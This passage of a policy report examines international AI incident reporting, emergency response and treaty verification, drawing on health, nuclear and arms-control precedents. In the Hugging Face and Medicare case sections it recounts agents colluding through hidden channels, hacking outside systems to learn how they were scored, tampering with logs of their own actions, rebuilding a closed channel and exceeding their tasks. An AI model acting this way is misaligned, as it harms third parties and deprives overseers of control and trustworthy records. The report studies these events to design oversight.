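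Four months is a short notice period, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements with notice periods that Koremenos and Nau analysed. They found longer periods in agreements that each party would be tempted to break, as an AI cap would be. The cap would limit training runs but not data centres, so a party could quietly build data centres while the cap was in force, then give notice and start a huge run four months later.

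Short notice is useful when the threat comes from outside the agreement, as in Finke's scenario, but it also makes it easier for a party to betray the others. Negotiators could set a notice period of four months if an independent body confirms that an outsider is close to the cap, and a year in all other cases. They could also let the remaining parties leave on the same day as the first, so that nobody gains a head start. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, had a rule of this kind. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended for all parties two years later.

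## Reporting incidents and responding to emergencies across borders

Governments can revise an agreement in time only if they learn quickly that something has gone wrong. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misread their instructions, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

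AI developers could repeat one another's mistakes. No single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

### From an event to a joint response

A reporting system for AI has to settle six things:

1. What counts. In the OECD's vocabulary, an AI incident has caused harm, while an AI hazard could plausibly do so. A near miss is a hazard that luck or a safeguard stopped in time, such as an agent that tried to break into another company's network and failed.
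2. Who reports to whom, and how fast. Usually the developer tells its own government, which tells other governments.
3. How to protect secrets and people. A report may reveal how an attack worked, and an employee who sends one may lose their job.
4. Who assesses the report. Somebody has to decide whether the event is real, how serious it is and whether it could spread.
5. Whom to warn. People who run similar systems need to know what to look for, even if they never learn the full story.
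6. What governments do together. They need to agree on this beforehand, because an agent can do a lot of damage during a week of negotiation.

Health and nuclear officials have had such systems for decades.

### The four questions of the health rules

The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement under the World Health Organization (WHO). Before governments revised them in 2005, countries had to report only a short list of diseases, and SARS, which spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, was too new to be on it. The revised rules replaced the list with criteria. Under CDC's *International Health Regulations*, from the American public health agency, a government should notify WHO if it answers yes to any two of four questions:

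- Does the event have a serious effect on public health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a real danger that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a real danger that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

The second question makes the test useful for unpredictable risks. A government can answer it before anyone has identified the disease, and a strange event that might spread is reportable even if few people are ill. A few diseases, including smallpox, are so dangerous that governments must report every case without using the test.

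Countries should assess urgent events within 48 hours and notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, according to WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO, 2023). The rules cover chemical and radiological events, as well as events of unknown cause. WHO may also act on reports from other sources, so it can respond to an outbreak that a government hasn't reported.

The main weakness is that the 24 hours in Article 6, as reproduced by the Council of the EU, run from the government's assessment rather than from the event. In West Africa, Ebola spread for about three months before laboratories identified it in March 2014, so governments had nothing to report until then. WHO (2023) published proposals from Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand to add the 48-hour limit on assessment to the duty to notify. That would make slow assessment a clearer breach, but it wouldn't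 help a country whose clinics can't recognise the disease.

Governments may also not report incidents because they fear being penalised. The encyclopaedia article *International Health Regulations* cites fear of travel and trade restrictions as a reason not to report. According to the article, seven reviews of the Ebola response blamed much of the delay on poor compliance with the rules and found that countries couldn't reliably assess their own capacities. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted flights from southern Africa within days. Similarly, if a government reports a dangerous AI model, other countries could ban its companies' products.

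### The nuclear convention after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It needed the consent of only three states and entered into force a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties.

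The duty begins when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to, and may cross a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. The government responsible must "forthwith" tell the states at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what happened, when and where. It must then promptly share what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its protective measures, and update this information as the emergency develops. It can mark these details as confidential. Every party must name a contact point available at all hours.

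These provisions would suit AI well because they separate a short warning from a fuller account and let a government give the warning before it knows the cause. But the trigger for reporting is narrower than the health test. It excludes near-meltdowns that don't threaten a neighbouring country and many accidents with nuclear weapons, which states "may" report but don't have to.

The convention failed in autumn 2017, when laboratories across Europe detected the radioactive metal ruthenium-106 in the air. *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, by the French nuclear regulator ASN, concluded that only an uncontrolled release could explain it. It also noted that no country had told the IAEA it was the source, although the convention requires this. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* reported that researchers suspected the Mayak nuclear complex,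 but Russian officials denied it was the source. An international commission investigated but reached no joint conclusion, which ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, said it regretted.

The levels were too low to endanger the public, so the country responsible could have argued that the release didn't affect other countries' safety. A state that wants to hide an accident will usually find an argument like this. Other countries still knew that something had happened because they monitor the air. Governments have no comparable way to detect AI accidents. A company may notice an intruder in its network without realising that it is an AI agent or knowing whose agent it is.

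### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and from 8 July about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. On 11 July they began to attack Hugging Face, and about 700 took part. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway.

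The agents also researched how to tamper with the records of their own actions. METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. Incident investigators depend on such records, so a developer should store copies where its agents can't reach them.

OpenAI did not notice the breach for days, and the FBI became involved, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, drawing on a talk by OpenAI staff, reports that an unrelated outage had earlier revealed that agents had been sharing exploits for about two months. OpenAI closed the channel they used, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. A duty to report near misses might have covered that first discovery, but it would have helped Hugging Face only if reports were due within hours or days.

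METR's account is the best independent evidence, but it has limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They saw more than a thousand unredacted records and relied heavily on AI agents, which are often unreliable, to analyse them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, though METR states that it noted every removal that was important to the conclusions. The review did not cover earlier incidents or OpenAI's own investigation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* therefore distinguishes it from a root-cause investigation, which would establish why the agents behaved as they did.

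### The UN panel's brief

On 21 September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the incident. The accompanying statement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), quotes Yoshua Bengio on three conditions that researchers had long warned about: an AI system has a misaligned goal, is capable of pursuing it, and operates in an environment that allows it to. All three had now occurred together outside the laboratory.

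The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability, and it doesn't treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. People stopped these agents, but more capable ones may be better at hiding what they do. The panel also thinks a local failure could spread across borders, which might make AI safety a matter of collective security.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelines companies' liability. They have a point, since OpenAI set the impossible tasks, ran the test and missed the warnings. However, the panel does acknowledge that the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. An incident form should require companies to report both their own mistakes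 and why the agents acted as they did, because other developers need to know the latter to judge whether their own training methods produce similar agents.

### Reporting rules for AI

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It lists 29 items that a report can include, such as the type of harm, its severity and the system involved, so that countries can compare cases. It creates no duty to report and sets no deadline.

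The OECD also runs a monitor that finds AI incidents in the news. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classes the break-in as an incident, not a hazard, on the grounds that it disrupted critical infrastructure. Whether Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, counts as critical infrastructure is debatable, and the OECD doesn't present the monitor's entries as its official view. Because the monitor relies on the news, it can't warn anyone about an incident before journalists report it.

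Binding deadlines come from national and regional law. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Paris Declaration published by the Government of the Netherlands includes a promise of rapid alerts but no deadline.

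The scope of these rules matters as much as their speed. Under the Californian law, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model to evade its developer's controls also counts, but only if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the agents' tampering counts.

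Küsters argues that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model that broke out was unreleased. But METR found that several OpenAI models took part, so the duties might still apply to any that OpenAI was already selling in Europe. Either way, the exemption leaves a serious gap, because developers test the most dangerous abilities before release. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, also recommends that governments regulate how companies use models internally.

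### Applying the rules to the break-in

The health test needs small changes for AI. Its first question becomes whether the harm is serious, and its last question becomes whether other countries might restrict the product or service.

| Question | Answer for the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Is the harm serious? | Doubtful: the agents compromised a company's systems but stole no customer data |
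| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes: hundreds of agents worked together on an attack that nobody had ordered |
| Could it spread across borders? | Yes: the agents had reached the internet, and people in many countries use Hugging Face |
| Might other countries impose restrictions? | Possibly |

Two clear yes answers are enough, so the American government would have had to notify other countries even though the damage was limited. A rule that required deaths or large losses would not have covered the event.

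Suppose that on 16 July OpenAI understood what had happened and immediately told the American government. The date is hypothetical, but it falls between the end of the attack on 13 July and the first entry in the OECD's monitor on 21 July.

| Rule | Who would tell whom | Deadline | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear convention, adapted | The United States would tell affected states and an international agency | 16 July | Doubtful, because the harm abroad was small |
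| Health rules, adapted | The United States would tell an international agency | 19 July | Yes |
| New York's law | OpenAI would tell the state | 19 July | No, because it was not yet in force |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | OpenAI would tell the European Commission's AI Office | 21 July | Probably not for the unreleased model |
| California's law | OpenAI would tell the state's emergency office | 31 July | Arguable |
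| US-China channel | The United States would tell China | None published | No, because it did not exist until September |

No rule that clearly applied in July required anyone to tell another government. Even if California's law applied, its deadline fell ten days after the incident was in the news. An international duty to report would not fix this delay if national reporting stayed slow. If OpenAI had used all 15 days and federal officials had then used the three days allowed under the health timetable, other governments would have heard on 3 August.

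### An intrusion in Australia

Another OpenAI incident did cross a border. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

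| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an Australian government inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Officials notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

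With a contact point available day and night, as in the nuclear convention, officials would have seen the message perhaps a day and a half sooner, and it would have reached senior officials faster. A 72-hour reporting deadline starting on 12 August would have saved almost four weeks. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know about the incident. Reporting rules therefore also need to require companies to monitor agents and review their records, because a company that looks less carefully will otherwise find less to report.

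### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he had proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reported that Chinese state media mentioned talks on AI but gave no specifics. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal. This made it easier to discuss alerts without first settling a trade dispute.

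According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), Presidents Trump and Xi agreed later that week to create the channel, although their summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

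The criteria could resemble those in a 1971 agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Including "unexplained" incidents, like including "unexpected" events in the health test, means officials can send the message before they understand what happened. For AI, the two governments could promise to report any agent that is attacking systems in the other country without authorisation, even if they don't yet know why.

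A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Routine contact between technical staff would help, because they could test the line every month and ask about small anomalies without involving ministers.

### What governments could do together

The easiest joint response is to share a description of the agent's behaviour so that others can search their own systems for it. Governments could also ask developers and victims to preserve records. If an intrusion was accidental, governments could say so publicly to prevent retaliation.

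An AI agent needs computers to run on and accounts to work through, so its developer can stop it by shutting down the copies on its own machines, while cloud companies shut down copies elsewhere. If the copies are in several countries, the authorities have to act at about the same time, or surviving copies could start new ones. In January 2021, police from eight countries together took control of servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented out. That investigation had begun in 2018. Governments could act faster in an AI emergency only if they had already chosen which officials can order a shutdown and practised with the companies.

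If the model's weights are public, the response would have to focus on repairing the systems under attack. Many countries lack the experts to do this. In 1986, alongside the convention on notification, governments adopted a second convention that lets a state request help with a nuclear accident through the IAEA. A similar convention for AI could maintain a list of specialists ready to travel or work remotely.

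The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to examine which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower inquiries first to establish the basic facts.

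### Liability, secrecy, false alarms and blame

Companies hesitate to report because a report can become evidence against them. Aviation deals with this partly by separating learning from punishment. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. American law also keeps the conclusions of official accident investigators out of lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue using other evidence.

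AI rules could follow this pattern by reducing fines for prompt reporting while leaving companies liable for the harm. Full immunity would go too far, because a careless developer could escape responsibility just by reporting an incident. Voluntary disclosure isn't enough. METR acknowledged that its concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason for that concern.

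Secrecy is easier to manage if reports come in two parts. The first, for everyone at risk, covers what to look for and how to protect themselves. The second, with details that could help attackers or competitors, goes only to a small group of cleared experts. Employees also need a way to report directly to a regulator, since a company may not forward complaints about itself. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new disease, later named COVID-19.

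False alarms are a problem of scale. Suppose a developer monitors a million agent runs a day, of which ten are dangerous, and its detector catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless runs:

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. Küsters sees this as a basic weakness of monitoring agents through their written reasoning. Developers therefore have to filter alarms before they reach governments, and how strictly they should do so depends on what the recipient will do:

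send the alert if probability that it is real > cost of responding ÷ harm that responding would prevent

Alerting other companies and asking them to search their records, at a cost of $1 million, is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing $100 million of damage. Asking them to suspend a service, at a cost of $50 million, is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50%. Nobody will know these figures precisely, but the comparison supports sending early warnings freely and requiring much better evidence for suspensions.

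Governments also need to be able to report without admitting fault. Georg Steinhauser, who helped trace the 2017 ruthenium release, said that his team wanted "to learn lessons", not to blame Russia, but a country accused of causing an accident may not see the difference. An initial AI alert could give only the time, the systems affected and the behaviour to look for, leaving a later inquiry to determine who was responsible. In return, other governments could promise not to restrict the reporting country's products merely because it had sent the alert.

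## Checking that the parties comply

A government that has promised to report AI incidents can break its promise by saying nothing, and its partners may never find out. Verification means gathering and checking evidence of whether parties are keeping their commitments, and it matters most when each party would gain by cheating.

### How certain the parties must be

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The talks on a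 complete ban failed, and that year's treaty did not ban underground tests.

Verification therefore has to satisfy governments, and the politicians at home who might oppose the agreement. It doesn't have to be perfect. If a state gains nothing from a breach that others discover, it will do better to comply when

chance of being caught > gain from cheating ÷ (gain from cheating + loss if caught)

Verification must be much better when penalties are weak. Suppose a secret training run would be worth 10 to a state if undetected. If being caught would cost the state 30, a chance of detection above 25% deters it, but if being caught would cost only 2, the chance has to be above 83%.

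Violations also have to be detected early enough for others to act. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon. Governments have set no comparable target for AI.

### A process, a quantity or a property

| What the rule is about | Question for inspectors | Possible evidence | How hard it is to check |
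|---|---|---|---|
| A process | Did the developer run the required test before release? | Dated records, interviews, an observer at the test | Easiest, although a developer can run a test carelessly |
| A quantity | Did the training run stay below the agreed amount of compute? | Chip records, electricity use, the size of the model and its training data | Harder, because inspectors must also look for undeclared runs |
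| A property | Is the model safe? | Tests, examination of the model's internal workings, experience of its use | Hardest |

An inspector can confirm that a model refused all 500 dangerous requests in a test, but this doesn't prove that it would refuse the next one. Testers can't try every situation, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that compliance with a technical rule doesn't prove that a model is safe. Inspectors might establish that a model used less compute than the limit allows, but the limit itself might be too high to ensure safety.

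Checking that an AI model is safe is harder than checking a mathematical proof, because mathematicians agree exactly on what counts as a valid step, while nobody has an equally exact definition of a safe model. Taylor (2026) notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results in summer 2026, with proofs that others could check. The same summer, systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked outside organisations during testing. Taylor, who set up the American government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company, argues that the capacity to check AI systems is falling behind their abilities. He recommends public, standardised testing tools.

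Negotiators can sometimes replace a requirement with one that is easier to check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), by researchers from China and several Western countries, examines how to turn goals into "concrete, checkable claims". For example, "the model remains under human control" could become "staff shut down every running copy within ten minutes during an unannounced drill". Inspectors could watch the drill, though a model that passed might still be dangerous in other ways.

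### What each method can detect

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four parts. Inspectors need to check that developers trained and used their declared models as they claim, that those models meet the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. Most methods help with only some of these. The paper covers only large-scale AI, meaning work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months.

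| Method | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations by governments and developers | Contradictions in a party's own figures | Anything the party leaves out |
| Independent evaluation | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in the models that evaluators receive | Abilities that the tests don't bring out, and models that nobody submits |
| Audits | Skipped tests, ignored procedures and inconsistent records | Dangers that the procedures overlook |
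| Chip and data-centre records | Large training runs in known data centres | Work in unknown data centres, and small-scale use of a finished model |
| Inspections | Differences between a site and its declaration | Activity at sites that inspectors don't know about |
| Satellite images and energy data | Large buildings, cooling equipment and unusual demand for power | What the computers are calculating |
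| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false records of any kind | Projects whose members all keep the secret |

Independent evaluation and audits are already spreading at the national level. California's frontier AI law lets companies design their own safeguards while government bodies check their claims. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach as a way to collect evidence for later rules. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that leading American companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

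When a company hires its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the following year, after hiding huge debts in accounts that Andersen had approved. An international agreement could avoid this problem by having a public body choose the auditors and charge the companies for the audits.

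Checking a quantity of compute resembles checking a company's accounts. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each of which does about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and they run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds):

10,000 × (5 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP

If the operator declares work that adds up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, inspectors have to account for the other 9 × 10^24. The chips may have been idle, in which case the electricity meters should show lower consumption. Inspectors could also repeat a small part of the declared training to see whether they get the same result.

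Chips could eventually keep tamper-proof records of their own work, and encryption could let inspectors check those records without seeing a company's code or data. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to build such systems but judge that cheats could probably get round them until engineers make substantial progress. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he isn't an expert, concludes in the blog post *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably require governments to shut down data centres, since inspectors and satellites can confirm that a building is inactive. Better tools would let the data centres operate again for permitted work.

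Methods that rely on people are closer to being ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. It suggests offering asylum to people who report violations and setting up reporting channels that remain safe under intense state surveillance. Inspectors could also interview staff. These methods are particularly important for models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders find harder to monitor than released ones.

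Drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, Daley also explains that giving inspectors more access may reassure one state but expose another's secrets. For example, a chip log could reveal how a company trains its models. If negotiators limit access to protect secrets, more doubt about compliance remains, and domestic opponents can use that doubt to demand more access. Better tools for analysing the records don't solve this problem, because they help inspectors infer secrets as well as find violations.

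### Ten inspections with a shared blind spot

Repeating a weak check can make it strong. Suppose one inspection has a 20% chance of finding a hidden breach, so it misses with a probability of 0.8. If ten inspections are independent, meaning that a miss in one doesn't make a miss in another more likely, then

chance of finding the breach = 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Real inspections are rarely independent. Inspectors often share training, equipment and a list of sites. Suppose half of all possible breaches are of a kind that this team can't see at all, while each inspection has a 40% chance of finding any other breach. The average for a single inspection is still 20%, but ten inspections now do much worse:

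chance of finding the breach = 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^10) ≈ 50%

Ten more inspections would raise the chance of detecting a breach by less than half a percentage point. A whistleblower programme with an independent 30% chance of exposing any breach would raise it from 50% to about 65%. Adding a different kind of check is therefore usually better than repeating the same one.

A state that intends to cheat will look for the weakest check. If the parties would detect 90% of breaches in known data centres but only 30% in hidden ones, Baker and colleagues' reasoning implies an overall detection rate of 30%, not an average of the two. Governments should therefore spend first on detecting the breaches they are most likely to miss.

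### Nuclear safeguards and the Biological Weapons Convention

Panda and McKeon (2026) write in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people who cite nuclear verification as a model for AI often confuse two different systems. The IAEA checks that countries' civilian nuclear programmes remain civilian. Arms-control verification lets states check one another's weapons under terms they have negotiated. It can be very intrusive, as when American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It can also work from a distance, as with the network of sensors that monitors for nuclear tests.

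IAEA-style checks would suit a rule that civilian data centres may do only permitted work. A limit on the AI models that the United States and China may each train would be closer to arms control.

Under IAEA safeguards, each government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. In 1992 samples from North Korea showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. But inspectors had missed a large secret programme in Iraq until after the 1991 Gulf War, because they went only to the buildings Iraq had declared. Part of the programme was at a site they visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

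The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who suspected the truth couldn't prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet weapons programme after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992. Governments then spent six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets.

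The two cases suggest that inspections help, but not by how much. Nuclear material is also easier to check than germs, because producing it takes large plants and leaves measurable traces, whereas a laboratory can grow germs from a tiny sample. Training a frontier AI model is like producing nuclear material, because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power, which inspectors can look for. A finished model is more like a germ, because people can copy it cheaply and run it on far fewer machines. Inspections are therefore more promising for rules on training than for rules on how people use a model afterwards.

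### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about its dangers. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that verification makes enforcement fundamentally different for AI than for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who say that nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a powerful model to the public.

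Hatz accepts many of these differences but still thinks the comparison is useful because it provides concepts for describing rivalry, shows which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For instance, in 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locked in one country's lead might fail for the same reason. However, Hatz's sample probably favours the comparison because she included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI.

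Panda and McKeon add that politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that countries should work on governing AI at home before they aim for international frameworks. National rules would help verification, because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are training can't make a reliable declaration to anyone else. But national systems could take years to mature, and inspectors' methods need time to develop too.

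### A draft treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the strictest agreements so far, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers think that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably cause human extinction.

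| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The limit is less than a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train a new one on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

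Governments would find existing chips through sales records, intelligence, power data and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, each doing 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so smaller groups of chips pose little threat to the main limit.

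The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers train more capable models within the compute limit. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times more efficient each year, so an ability that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, barely above the level where monitoring starts. The treaty would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and the coalition would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

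If a country broke the rules, or built up dangerous capacity outside the treaty, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then escalate to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. That wording could cover sabotage or even military force, so a mistaken accusation could start a conflict. Conditions for ending the limits would include a long record of success in safety research.

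Scher and colleagues concede that their research ban is controversial and hope to keep it narrow, which would be difficult because the same technique may improve both a medical model and a general one. Inspectors would also have to judge what scientists may study, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. But without the ban, the compute limit would gradually lose its effect, so negotiators can't drop the most objectionable part and keep the rest.

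The paper acknowledges that its proposal isn't politically feasible at present. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. The treaty also relies on the assumption that dangerous AI will continue to need large amounts of training compute, and it leaves existing chips in place, so a country that openly abandoned it might advance quickly. In a talk about the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher cites the nuclear, biological and ozone agreements only as partial precedents.

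Critics may also worry about concentrated power. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the treaty, and governments would gain new powers to monitor computing and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could give between one and ten people control of superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence soon. They also suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries, but a council of two countries offers little shared control.

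### More modest models

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can set constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI that allow for verification, reporting and independent audits. Such constraints don't in themselves require companies to halt development. For instance, a company might have to test a model at fixed stages of training and show an auditor the results before continuing.

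Auditors could check compliance with such duties without tracking down every chip or policing research, so this approach is less intrusive than Scher and colleagues' treaty and would probably be easier to negotiate. However, a company could complete every required step and still build a dangerous model. The approach also gives little protection against secret projects, because auditors can examine only the developers they know about. Process rules may be enough for governments that fear careless companies, but those that fear a rival's secret project will also want chip records and inspections.

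Daley considers an intermediate agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them, without limiting their size. Each country would get advance warning of the other's runs, but no promise of restraint. Such a deal is plausible if neither expects a small lead to become permanent, but a country that expected a decisive advantage would have no reason to reveal its progress.

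### The network of testing institutes

Audits and evaluations are useful internationally only if different countries get comparable results. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched a network of national AI safety institutes. The founding countries included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China.

The network's main achievement has been to find out why test results differ. In its first joint exercise, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, multilingual ability and the tendency to invent facts. They found that small differences in method could change the scores. In a second exercise in 2025, the network compared safeguards in ten languages and found them somewhat weaker outside English. It also found that when AI models grade other models' answers, their grades sometimes differ from those of human graders. A third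 exercise tested agents, whose results also depend on choices such as how many attempts they get.

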